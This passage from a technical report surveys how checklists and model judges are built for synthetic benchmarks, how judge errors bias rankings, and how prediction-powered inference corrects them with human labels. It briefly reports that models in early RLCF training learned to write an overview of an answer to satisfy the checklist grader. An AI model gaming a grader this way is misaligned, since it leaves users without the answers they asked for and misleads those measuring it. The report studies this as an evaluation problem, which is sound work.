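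Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) noticed this weakness and tried to correct it in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* by showing the checklist writer flawed answers. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), is for training models, but a benchmark could use the same checklists. Four small models, the smallest with half a billion parameters, answer the instruction. A model with 72 billion parameters then reads their answers and writes a checklist of all the ways an answer could fail. If one of the small models left out which building the water notice was for, the larger model might add a question about it.

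Viswanathan and colleagues compared the two methods on instructions from InFoBench. They graded the checklists for 50 instructions by hand, without knowing which method had produced each, and preferred the ones based on flawed answers for 56% of the instructions and the direct ones for 38%. GPT-4o graded the checklists for all 500 instructions and preferred the same method by 51% to 41%. The two evaluations disagree on comprehensiveness, the quality that flawed answers should improve most, although the researchers write that the evaluations point in the same direction. Checklists based on flawed answers scored 82% on comprehensiveness in the manual grading, compared with 74% for direct ones, but GPT-4o gave them 65%, compared with 69%.

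Training also exposed a gap in the checklists, as models in early experiments sometimes learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added the same question to every checklist, about whether the response addresses the request directly and suits its context, and gave it the maximum weight. Benchmarking doesn't involve training the models being tested, so a similar gap could go unnoticed until developers start to optimise for the benchmark.

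*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), by a different team from RefineBench's, uses one checklist for a whole type of task, such as summarising news articles. People choose the qualities that matter, divide them into narrower ones and write a seed question for each. GPT-4o then expands the seeds with more detailed questions and questions from a different angle. For example, from "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" it derives the more detailed "Are proper nouns (names of people, places, etc.) spelled correctly?" and, from a different angle, a question about whether all the sentences are complete. Finally, GPT-4o removes questions that repeat each other, belong to another quality, or for which a yes would indicate a worse text. The team had also tried letting models choose the narrower qualities, but the models confused coherence with fluency.

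Most of CheckEval's correlation with human ratings seems to come from the seed questions. The average correlation was 0.48 on summaries and 0.55 on dialogues with the full procedure, and 0.46 and 0.53 without GPT-4o's additions. The checklists had a larger effect on agreement between judges. When 12 models rated summaries, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.09 with an earlier method that uses numerical scales and 0.48 with CheckEval. Higher agreement does not show that a checklist is complete, because judges who use the same checklist share any omissions in it.

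*WildBench* (2024), a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users, also uses human revision of model drafts, as FB-Bench and RefineBench do. Its judge follows the checklist more loosely than the others, reading it as guidance before writing an analysis of the answer and giving an overall score from 1 to 10. The judge can consider faults that no checklist question covers, but readers cannot trace the score back to individual questions.

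Wei and colleagues adopt WildBench's idea of a checklist for each request but have a small model answer the checklist questions one by one. GPT-4o writes five to ten questions once for each request, and the small model can then grade any number of answers cheaply. The researchers describe the questions as a way of passing a strong model's knowledge to a weak judge.

A strong model's written analysis may pass on its opinions as well as its knowledge. In a preliminary experiment, Wei and colleagues gave other judges GPT-4o's analysis of each answer. The analysis evidently helped Qwen2-1.5B, a very small model, whose agreement rose from 36% to 70% with GPT-4o and from 36% to 58% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The much larger Qwen2-72B mostly moved towards GPT-4o's view, since its agreement with GPT-4o rose from 61% to 74% while its agreement with Claude stayed at about 62%. A checklist should have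 less of this effect, because GPT-4o writes it without commenting on a particular answer.

The main designs compare as follows:

| Pipeline | Input | Procedure | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | Instruction | A model writes questions in one step | Unweighted checklist for each instruction |
| RLCF | Instruction and flawed answers | A model lists possible failures | Weighted checklist for each instruction |
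| CheckEval | Qualities and seed questions from people | GPT-4o expands and filters the questions | Unweighted checklist for a type of task |
| RefineBench | Problem and correct answer | Three models draft, people revise | Unweighted checklist for each problem |
| WildBench | Real user's request | Models draft, people revise | Guidance for an overall score |

These steps are largely interchangeable. In AutoChecklist, Zhou and Tan separate the work into a generator, optional refiners and a scorer. Their generators cover the approaches of TICK, RLCF and CheckEval, plus two other approaches. One turns a collection of reviews or complaints into general criteria, and the other extracts criteria from people and models who think aloud while evaluating. Refiners merge duplicate questions or drop those that a model could not reliably answer. A user could write questions with TICK's method, remove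 duplicates and apply a weighted score, a combination that none of the original papers tested.

Zhou and Tan also tested TICK's method and a version of RLCF's on the same 100 pairs of answers, where people had preferred one answer in each pair. The preferred answer scored higher in 75 pairs with TICK and 70 with RLCF, and most of the remaining pairs were ties or errors. A difference of five pairs is too small to establish that TICK is better, but it doesn't support the idea that flawed answers always improve a checklist. They then used four kinds of generator to score authors' replies to peer reviewers. The scores from all four correlated weakly with the reviewers' ratings, with correlations between 0.19 and 0.27.

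Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a broader comparison in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* The most useful way to write checklists varied with the judge model and the task. In some settings, it helped to use a checklist only for answers on which repeated judgments were inconsistent.

### Testing criteria on synthetic answers

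*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests each new checklist criterion on pairs of synthetic answers before accepting it, because a criterion that looks sensible can still reward wrong answers. In the paper's example, a checklist for a question about Australia's capital has one criterion for the correct city and two for style, so a polished wrong answer can outscore a plain "Canberra".

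It starts with an empty checklist. A model proposes a criterion, or a way to split an existing one, and the test then has two parts:

1. A model writes an answer that meets the new criterion and all the existing ones. It then edits the answer as little as possible so that it fails only the new criterion. Another model call compares the two versions.
2. A model writes the best answer it can that fails the new criterion from the start, then edits it to meet the criterion. Again, a model compares the two versions.

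The criterion stays only if the version that meets it wins both comparisons. The process runs for at most ten rounds and stops early if the checklist has not changed for five.

The second comparison guards against damage from editing. Suppose the task is to find the prime number among 21, 27 and 29, and the proposed criterion is that the answer must check the options in at least two steps. The first answer shows that 21 and 27 have factors and then that 29 does not. When a model edits it to fail the criterion, only "C" remains, so the original wins easily. In the second comparison, the model writes that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. This is a sound justification in one step. Adding another step doesn't improve it, so the comparison ends in a tie and the pipeline drops the criterion as unnecessary.

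Yang and colleagues first tested whether a model judges checklists better by comparing answers written to satisfy them than by reading the checklists themselves. They added a plausible but harmful criterion to existing checklists and asked a model which version was better. On checklists from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose correctly in 40% of cases when it read the checklists and in 91% when it compared the answers.

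They then applied the finished checklists to nine sets of answer pairs in which the better answer was known. With the same judge for all methods, the average accuracy was:

| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| A checklist from a plain prompt | 71.1% |
| TICK | 71.6% |
| RocketEval | 73.3% |
| Rubrics on Trial, first comparison only | 76.1% |
| Rubrics on Trial, second comparison only | 77.3% |
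| Rubrics on Trial, both comparisons | 79.2% |

Both comparisons contribute to a substantial gain over a plain prompt, but the size of the gain depends on the generator. On JudgeBench, one of the three sources of these pairs, the improvement was 10.9 percentage points with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 with GPT-4.1. The method also relies on a model to judge which synthetic answer is better. If that model is biased toward long answers, it may accept criteria that make answers longer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it may also misjudge answers it cannot verify, such as complex code.

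Some pipelines train a model to write better checklists. *IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trains one to split instructions into individual constraints. *GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no human labels during the main phase of training. Its model writes eight checklists for the same request, and another model writes an answer to suit each. Every answer is then graded against every checklist. A checklist earns a high reward if the answer written for it also scores well on the others, and smaller rewards for distinguishing between answers and for avoiding repetition. This should discourage narrow checklists, but the model gets no signal about a requirement that all eight omit.

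### Weights

Even when two builders agree on the questions, their weights can put the same answers in a different order. Take three questions with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Answer A meets the first two, and answer B meets only the third:

| Weights | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Equal | 2/3 = 0.67 | 1/3 = 0.33 |

B wins under the first set of weights, and A wins under the second. Here B leads whenever the third question carries more than half of the total weight. Over a whole benchmark, such reversals can cancel out if they help different candidates on different tasks, but not if the weights consistently favour one quality. For example, a generator that always gives most of the weight to factual accuracy helps every candidate whose answers are accurate but badly formatted.

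An unweighted checklist still gives each quality an implicit weight, set by the number of questions about it. If two out of ten questions are about spelling, spelling makes up 20% of the score. In CheckEval, GPT-4o adds variants of the seed questions, so the variants it generates partly determine these weights.

For RLCF, the model that writes the questions also gives each one a weight from 0 to 100. The judge scores each question from 0 to 100 instead of answering yes or no, and these scores are combined in the usual weighted average. Viswanathan and colleagues average 25 judge scores per question to reduce random variation. Where a program can check the requirement, they average its result with the judge's score. For a request to write a sentence with the word "dense", the model gave a weight of 100 to whether the sentence contains the word and 75 to whether it is coherent and grammatical.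 A meaningless string of words containing "dense" would therefore score 100/175, or 57%, if it got full marks on the first question and none on the second.

The programs need checking too. In one example, the task was to translate a greeting into Spanish, and the program accepted a jumble of languages and symbols that the model judge scored 0.

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, leaves the weights to physicians. They write the criteria for each medical conversation and assign points, which are negative for harmful or otherwise undesirable content. The score is the sum of the points for all criteria that apply to the answer, divided by the sum of the positive points:

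score = (w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ) / P

Here wᵢ is the number of points for criterion i, zᵢ is 1 if the answer does what criterion i describes and 0 otherwise, and P is the sum of the positive points. For example, a hypothetical checklist gives 5 points for advising a patient to seek emergency care, 3 for asking about other symptoms and −4 for recommending a dangerous dose. An answer that does all three would score (5 + 3 − 4)/8 = 0.5.

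For GenRubric, Chen and colleagues use the same formula to measure how well an answer does on other checklists. To measure how well a checklist separates answers, they use a second formula that always gives a result between 0 and 1. It subtracts the lowest possible total, here −4, from the points and divides by the sum of all weights without their signs, here 12:

| Answer | Points | Divided by positive points | Rescaled to 0–1 |
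|---|---|---|---|
| Both good points, no dangerous dose | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both good points and the dangerous dose | 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Blank | 0 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Only the dangerous dose | −4 | −0.50 | 0.00 |

The second formula is equivalent to replacing "recommends a dangerous dose" (−4) with "avoids recommending a dangerous dose" (+4), so a blank answer earns a third of the marks. Both formulas rank the answers to a single question in the same order. But rewriting penalties as positive criteria can change how candidates rank over many questions, because it changes how much each question contributes to the average.

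RocketEval can use human scores to learn how much each checklist question should count. The small judge first answers each question separately, and the question's score reflects the judge's confidence. If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the question gets 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75 instead of 1. If human scores are available for some responses, RocketEval fits a statistical model that predicts them from the checklist results. Otherwise, it takes the plain average of the question scores.

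Learned weights, unlike the others, can be tested by checking whether they predict human scores on new answers. But they reflect whatever influenced the human graders. If the graders tended to reward length, questions that long answers usually pass will get more weight. The weights may also work poorly for new models that make different mistakes from the models people scored.

### Labels for tests of judges

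A judging benchmark needs a label for which of two answers is better. Builders can avoid human labelling by creating the difference themselves. In RankJudge, the generator plants one flaw in a conversation. Builders can also edit a mistake into a finished answer or, as in Prometheus, ask a model for answers of a set quality.

An edit can do more damage than the builder intended. One edit to the prime-number answer removed the whole justification and left only "C", which made the answer worse in several ways at once. A judge that simply prefers longer answers would choose correctly on such a pair without recognising the intended flaw. RankJudge reduces the chance of such lucky successes by also asking the judge which turn contains the flaw and what type it is. Planted flaws are also limited to those the builders thought of, so a judge could recognise every type in RankJudge and still miss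 a kind of mistake that models make in practice.

*JudgeBench* (2024) gets its labels from problems with known answers. For difficult questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, it pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one, both written by a model. The judge sees each pair in both orders, so favouring the first answer gives no advantage. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a survey of benchmarks and agents, even GPT-4o often did only slightly better than guessing on the 350 pairs. Judges have improved since then. With the checklists from Rubrics on Trial, GPT-4.1-mini preferred the correct solution in 68% of pairs for coding, 74% for knowledge, 86% for mathematics and 90% for reasoning.

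These labels depend only on the final result. A solution that reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out is labeled better than a careful solution with a slip in the last line. A judge that spots the faulty reasoning and prefers the careful solution is marked wrong. The pairs also never contain two correct answers of different quality, so a judge could do very well on JudgeBench and still be unable to tell a clear notice about the water supply from a confusing but accurate one.

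## What statistical theory says about model-written labels

All of these pipelines let some errors through. Statistical theory can show which errors change a ranking and how many human labels it takes to correct them.

### Errors that shift scores and errors that change the order

A candidate's score is the sum of four parts:

score = true quality + common bias + candidate-dependent bias + noise

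A *common bias* raises or lowers every candidate's score by the same amount. A *candidate-dependent bias* favours some candidates over others. Noise is the luck of which items are in the test and how the judge happens to grade them. Here is an invented case without noise:

| Candidate | True quality | With a common bias of +8 | Candidate-dependent bias | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 78 | +6 | 84 |
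| B | 73 | 81 | −2 | 79 |
| C | 76 | 84 | −4 | 80 |

The common bias makes every score too high but leaves C ahead of B and B ahead of A. The candidate-dependent bias puts A, the worst candidate, first. A longer test would not correct this ranking, because extra items reduce only the noise. With scores around 80%, the standard error is about 1.8 points on 500 yes/no items and 0.2 points on 50,000, and A would lead on both.

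Real judges rarely add the same amount to every score. Suppose a judge passes a share *a* of the good answers and a share *f* of the bad ones, and these shares are the same for all candidates. If a candidate's true score is x, the measured score is

f + (a − f)x

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out that the judge multiplies every true difference by a − f, a quantity called Youden's J. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a judge that passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. This judge turns a true score of 50% into 60%, leaves 75% unchanged and turns 90% into 84%. The bias differs between candidates, but their order stays the same as long as J is positive. However, a gap of 5 points shrinks to 3, so detecting it takes nearly three times as many items.

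The judge can rank two candidates in the wrong order when *a*, the share of correct answers it passes, or *f*, the share of wrong answers it passes, differs between them. Suppose candidate A is correct 80% of the time and candidate B 76%, and the judge passes 90% of the correct answers from both. If it passes 30% of A's wrong answers but 60% of B's, perhaps because B's are better written, A scores 0.72 + 0.06 = 78% and B scores 0.684 + 0.144 ≈ 83%.

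*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge can completely reverse a ranking. For example, a judge's answers might serve as the key for 100 yes/no questions, with 80 of them right. Candidates A and B both answer those 80 questions correctly. Of the other 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 15, so their true scores are 85 and 95. But the key is wrong on those 20 questions, so only wrong answers match it. A's measured score is therefore 80 + 15 = 95, and B's is 80 + 5 = 85. A benchmark runs this risk whenever its references come from a generator weaker than the candidates.

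A judge's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to whether its ranking of models is reliable. Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3-70B's answers to grade the ten best models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The ranking changed substantially, although 79% of those answers were right. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, but made its mistakes at random, kept the order almost perfectly.

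A high agreement rate doesn't rule out a large bias either. If a judge agrees with people on a share r of pass/fail verdicts, its bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. At 91%, about the rate reported for FB-Bench's judge, one candidate could score 9 points too high and another 9 points too low. To guarantee that two candidates 2 points apart are ranked correctly, agreement would have to exceed 99% for both. This is the worst case, and actual biases may be much smaller.

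Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured how much error rates vary in practice. Three judges read fixes that 35 coding agents proposed for 250 real software problems, and automatic tests determined which fixes worked. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, accepted between 2% and 69% of the failed fixes, depending on the agent. All three accepted more of the failed fixes from stronger agents, even on the same problems. This bias tends to exaggerate real differences, and none of the 20 planned comparisons between versions of an agent produced a statistically significant reversal.

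In a test with customer-service agents, a judge model reversed the ranking of two agents. GPT-4o did 9 points worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on retail tasks according to the final state of the database, but GPT-6 Sol rated it 17.8 points better. Claude habitually called a tool and replied to the customer in the same turn, which the written policy forbids and the database check does not cover. GPT-6 Sol was instructed to assess whether the agent had followed the policy, so its verdict is defensible. Part of the apparent judge error is therefore a disagreement about what counts as success, which a checklist has to settle before anyone can measure bias.

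### How errors build up in a chain

An FB-Bench-style item is sound only if all its parts are. Suppose that the reference is right 95% of the time, that the feedback fits 95% of the time when the reference is right, and that the checklist is sound 90% of the time when both are. The share of sound items is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.812

Of 1,000 items, about 188 have at least one faulty part, although no step fails more than a tenth of the time.

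This calculation doesn't assume that the errors are independent, because the second and third rates apply only to items that are sound so far. Multiplying the error-free shares does require independence if a builder checks each part separately and finds error rates of 5%, 5% and 10%. With those rates, the share of sound items could be anywhere from 80%, if no item has two faults, to 90%, if the faults overlap as much as possible.

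When one model writes every part of an item, the faults probably cluster. In FB-Bench's chain, for example, one wrong reference can cause errors in the later parts. Clustering leaves more items fully sound than multiplying the parts' accuracy rates would suggest, but the faulty ones are harder to spot.

Checking models' mistakes can cluster too. Suppose a check misses 20% of the 188 faulty items, which leaves 38. A second check that also misses 20%, independently of the first, would leave about 8, but one that misses the same items would still leave 38. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. More accurate models may therefore make fewer mistakes but be worse at catching each other's.

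Larger panels help less than their size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones, and the best single judge did better than the panel. For n equally correlated votes, a standard formula for the effective number of votes is n/(1 + (n − 1)c), where c is the correlation between any two. Nine votes are equivalent to two when c is about 0.44. Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of checklist judge made errors in the same places and agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

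Faulty references can also bias scores in favor of a candidate that shares the generator's mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong reference, and two candidates each truly answer 800 correctly. On the 50 faulty questions, the candidate related to the generator repeats its mistake 30 times and is right 15 times, while the unrelated candidate repeats the mistake 10 times and is right 35 times. Each repeated mistake counts as correct, so the related candidate scores 785 + 30 = 815 and the other scores 765 + 10 = 775, a gap of 4 percentage points between equally accurate models. If the related candidate is the generator itself, this is a form of self-bias, which later experiments measure directly.

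### Correcting many machine grades with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines cheap machine grades with a small number of human labels. A judge grades a large set of N answers from one candidate. On a separate random sample of n answers from the same candidate, both the judge and people give verdicts. The sample shows how far the judge's average is from the human one, and PPI adjusts for the difference:

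estimate = H + λ(M − m)

Here H is the human average on the sample, m is the judge's average on the same sample, and M is the judge's average on the large set. The weight λ comes from *PPI++* (2023), a refinement of the method. With λ = 0 the machine grades have no influence, and with λ = 1 the estimate is the judge's average on the large set minus its measured bias. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, so the choice affects only its precision. Its variance is

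V = σ²ₕ/n + λ²σ²ⱼ(1/N + 1/n) − 2λC/n

where σ²ₕ and σ²ⱼ are the variances of the human and machine verdicts and C is their covariance. The variance is lowest at λ = C/((1 + n/N)σ²ⱼ).

Suppose 2,000 machine grades average 0.78. On a separate 200 answers the judge passes 80%, people pass 72%, and they disagree on 16%. These rates fix all four combinations:

| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
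| Judge passes | 136 | 24 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 32 |

With full correction, the estimate is 0.72 + (0.78 − 0.80) = 0.70. The human variance is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016, and the covariance is 136/200 − 0.72 × 0.80 = 0.104. The judge's variance is 0.16 on the sample and 0.1716 on the large set. Using each figure for its own set gives a best weight of 0.59 and these results:

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent human labels |
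|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only (λ = 0) | 0.720 | 0.032 | 200 |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 0.700 | 0.029 | 236 |
| Best weight (λ = 0.59) | 0.708 | 0.027 | 287 |
| Machine grades only | 0.780 | 0.009 | – |

The last column is 200 times the variance with human labels only, divided by the method's variance. The uncorrected machine average has by far the smallest standard error, but it estimates the wrong quantity. Its usual 95% interval runs from 0.76 to 0.80 and contains none of the other three estimates.

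Judging more answers by machine would add little. Even with unlimited machine grades, the 200 human labels would be only as informative as about 301 human labels alone. In general, machine grades can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between human and machine verdicts and ρ² is about 0.34 here. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) turns this into a planning rule. With plenty of machine grades, the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of roughly ρ², or about a third in this example.

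PPI corrects only errors measured against human judgments. FB-Bench's annotators graded replies with the published checklists, so their verdicts could help correct for the judge misreading a checklist, but not for a checklist that demands the wrong number. To correct for that, people would have to judge each answer against the original request, without the checklist.

### Why a weaker judge saves at most half of the labels

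A better formula cannot avoid this limit. For pass/fail verdicts, Dorner and colleagues prove that PPI with the best weight has the lowest possible variance among unbiased methods that use the same random samples and have no other information about the judge's errors. They also bound ρ² for a judge grading a candidate at least as good as itself. If the judge's agreement with the true verdicts is at least 50% but no higher than the candidate's true score, ρ² is at most one half. The judge's grades can then at most double the value of the human labels, so at least half of those labels are still needed, however many answers the judge grades.

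For example, a candidate might get 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge might give the right verdict on 90. In the most informative case, the judge catches all 10 bad answers and also fails 10 good ones. Half of its fails are then false alarms, ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8. As the candidate improves, a judge with as many errors as the candidate still produces at least one false alarm for every bad answer it catches, so the factor approaches 2 but never exceeds it.

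Other patterns of error are less useful. A judge that marked a random tenth of the answers as failing would have the right average for this candidate and would agree with people 82% of the time. But its verdicts would contain no information about which answers are bad, so it would not reduce the number of human labels needed.

On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found a factor above 2 only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the factor came close to 2 for some candidates but stayed below it. These judges and candidates are old, but the bound depends on their relative accuracy, so it still applies when both improve.

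The bound has several exceptions:

- **Grading may be easier than answering.** Counting the words in a notice is easier than writing a good one, and a judge with a reliable answer key can be far more accurate than the candidate. A checklist helps in this way only if it is itself sound.
- **The candidate may be weaker than the judge.** If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the candidate, the limit rises to 2/ε. In the worked example the judge errs on 16% of answers and the candidate on 28%, so the limit is 3.5. The actual ceiling was 1.5, which shows how generous the limit can be.
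- **People may label answers selectively.** The theorem assumes random sampling. Sampling separately by subject can help if the judge is stronger than the candidate in some subjects, but when GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor stayed below 2 in all 57 MMLU subjects.
- **The judge may give probabilities.** These contain more information than a yes or no. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit of 2 to PPI with such scores when the judge is no better than the candidate, though they don't prove that PPI is still the best method. In their test, probabilities raised the factor slightly above 2 for a candidate 5% less accurate than the judge.

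A builder can also avoid the bound by making stronger assumptions about the judge's errors. This approach needs fewer labels, but its results are only as reliable as those assumptions.

### Reusing labels and comparing candidates

PPI needs new human labels for each candidate. With 200 for each of FB-Bench's 27 models, that would be 5,400. A tempting shortcut is to measure *a* and *f* once and reverse the earlier formula for every candidate:

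estimate = (measured score − f)/(a − f)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend this correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the worked example, *a* is 136/144 = 0.94 and *f* is 24/56 = 0.43, which gives an estimate of 0.68. Their variance formula gives a standard error of about 0.051, larger than the 0.032 from the human labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives conditions under which PPI has a strictly smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen. Rogan–Gladen has the advantage of remaining valid when the labelled answers contain a different share of good ones, provided *a* and *f* stay the same.

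A judge's error rates often differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma was actually 4.8 points better, but the raw grades of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind, and correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. Youden's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, and the correction divides any mismatch in error rates by J, so a low J magnifies it. PPI with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points, so a judge this poor can distort the results of even the safer method.

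Li found the same problem between versions of coding agents. Correcting a new version's score with the old version's error rates made the comparison worse in 59 of 60 cases and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Labels from an earlier version are evidently a poor substitute for labels from the current one.

Li also extends the efficiency result to differences between two candidates on the same tasks. If the judge has the same error rates for both, and both have equally variable outcomes and judge errors, then

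gain for the difference = gain for one score × (1 − r)/(1 − e)

The gain is the efficiency factor minus 1, r is the correlation between the two candidates' true outcomes, and e is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. If the factor for one score is 1.5, r is 0.6 and e is 0.2, the factor for the difference is 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25. Similar candidates succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, so the judge has few informative differences to detect. With web agents, Li measured average factors of 1.64 for single scores and 1.30 for differences. With coding agents, the averages were 1.13 and 1.08, and adding the judge to 80 pairs of test results narrowed the interval by only about 5%. Most of the precision in a close comparison therefore has to come from trusted labels.

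Some recent methods try to do without human labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) estimates error rates from several imperfect graders. It assumes that the graders' errors are independent given the true answer and observed features such as difficulty, and it recommends methods with human labels where that assumption is doubtful. The assumption is doubtful for judges from related models, because they may all pass the same wrong answer for the same reason, and their agreement then looks like evidence that the answer is right.

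## Studies that compare synthetic benchmark results with human ones

The most direct way to check a synthetic benchmark is to compare its results with human ones. Some researchers run the same systems on a synthetic test and a human-made one to see whether both rank the systems in the same order. Others have people and models grade the same answers and count how often the verdicts match. Comparing rankings tests the whole pipeline, from the prompts to the judge, but each system adds only one data point. Comparing verdicts yields thousands of data points, but it tests only the judge and not the questions or checklists.

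Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, call the comparison of rankings "benchmark agreement testing". Besides Spearman's correlation, researchers use two measures based on pairs of systems. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that both tests put in the same order. Kendall's tau is that share minus the share of pairs in opposite orders, so without ties it is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1. Four systems form six pairs, and if the tests disagree on one pair, the accuracy is 0.83 and tau is 0.67. A random order would average an accuracy of 0.5 and a tau of 0, so an accuracy of 0.85 is only 0.35 above chance.

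### Retrieval settings and answering models

van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and a language model answers from the passages it finds. They used two public question sets based on Wikipedia, SQuAD and ASQA, and two sets of real questions to a software company's assistants, Launchpad and Sales. Each had 94 to 100 questions. GPT-4o then wrote 100 new questions with reference answers for each document collection.

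The first experiment compared four versions of one system that differed only in retrieval. Three retrieved up to 1, 5 or 10 passages, and the fourth always retrieved 10, however poorly they matched the question. The versions' rankings on the synthetic and human questions were similar. Tau averaged 0.84 across the four datasets when BLEU was used to measure answer quality, and 0.67 with either ROUGE or a measure of semantic similarity.

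The exception was context precision, a model's rating of whether the most relevant passages come first, which had an average tau of 0.08. The top passage was usually enough to answer the synthetic questions, while the human questions often needed more. This is unsurprising, since GPT-4o wrote each synthetic question to be answerable from a given document.

The second experiment kept retrieval fixed and changed the model that writes the answers, which RAG researchers call the generator and this report calls the candidate. The candidates were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5, a Llama model and Claude 3 Haiku. The two kinds of questions often produced different rankings of these models, and tau was close to zero or negative for several combinations of dataset and measure.

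Van Elburg and colleagues suggest two reasons why the synthetic and human benchmarks ranked answering models differently. First, the synthetic questions were simpler and more specific. A human question in ASQA asks how many state parks there are in Virginia, which has had different answers over time, while a synthetic one asks which award an actor won at a particular festival. Such differences affect systems that share an answering model about equally, because those systems write in the same style, but they may affect different models differently. Second, GPT-4o may have had an advantage on questions and references in its own style. Rankings diverged even on measures that use no reference answer, so the questions alone can change the order. In terms of the statistical theory, the bias was mostly common to all candidates in the first experiment and candidate-dependent in the second.

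These results rest on very few systems. Of the 24 possible rankings of four systems, four give a tau of at least 0.67, so a random ranking would reach that level on one dataset one time in six. A high average over four datasets is less likely to occur by chance, but the systems were easy to rank because more passages generally led to better answers. The company datasets are also partly model-generated, because an expert produced their reference answers by editing a model's answers.

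### Valid items that rank models differently

Checking individual items cannot replace comparing how synthetic and human benchmarks rank models. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests, CondaQA (about negation) and DROP (about quantities). After several rounds of prompt revision, 73% of the new CondaQA questions and 89% of the new DROP questions met the original guidelines. The tests also include small edits to a passage or question that often change the answer. Language researchers generally preferred the model's edits to the human ones because the model's edits followed the guidelines better.

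Gill and colleagues attribute the preference for the model's edits to their simplicity, which made them easier to get right but less useful as a test. The human edits were harder for the models under test and produced a different ranking, especially when a model had to answer every variant of an item correctly.

Synthetic items can be hard. *InfoSynth* (Garg, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generated coding problems that were harder than those from earlier methods, and a manual check found 96% to 98% of the sampled problems correct. Its pipeline runs each solution against test cases, which is impossible for feedback such as a complaint about a notice to tenants. The study also did not check whether the problems rank models in the same order as a human-written test would.

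### Zero-Shot Benchmarking

*Zero-shot Benchmarking* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest favourable evidence on rankings. Its method requires a person to write only two prompts. One asks a model to write a test item and has blanks for details such as topic, difficulty, style and the user's background. The other asks a judge to score answers on a six-point scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 items per task and judged the answers.

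They compared the results with Chatbot Arena, where people enter their own prompts and choose the better of two answers. The table gives the share of pairs of models in the same order as in the Arena:

| Source of the ranking | English | Chinese | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-Shot Benchmarking | 85.7% | 83.5% | 84.8% | 84.6% |
| Standard benchmarks, average score | 82.7% | 82.7% | 75.8% | 79.5% |
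| Standard benchmarks, average rank | 88.7% | 85.3% | 72.7% | 82.1% |
| M-ArenaHard | 90.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 92.3% |

M-ArenaHard consists of difficult prompts from the Arena itself, translated where necessary and scored by the same judge, so Pombal and colleagues treat it as an upper bound.

The synthetic tests ordered models more accurately than the average score on standard benchmarks in all four languages, but averaging each model's ranks on those benchmarks worked better in English and Chinese. Some of the gaps amount to only a few pairs of models. The English scores are consistent with 22 models, or 231 pairs, of which the synthetic test ordered 198 correctly and the average score 191. The French scores are consistent with 12 models, or 66 pairs, and the synthetic test beat the supposed upper bound by one pair. The difference in cost is more impressive, at about $5 for the English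 test set compared with $500 for the original ArenaHard.

The synthetic test was less successful for translation. It matched professional translators' rankings on 79.0% of pairs, compared with 81% to 83% for four established automatic metrics, which had the advantage of using the same texts as the professionals.

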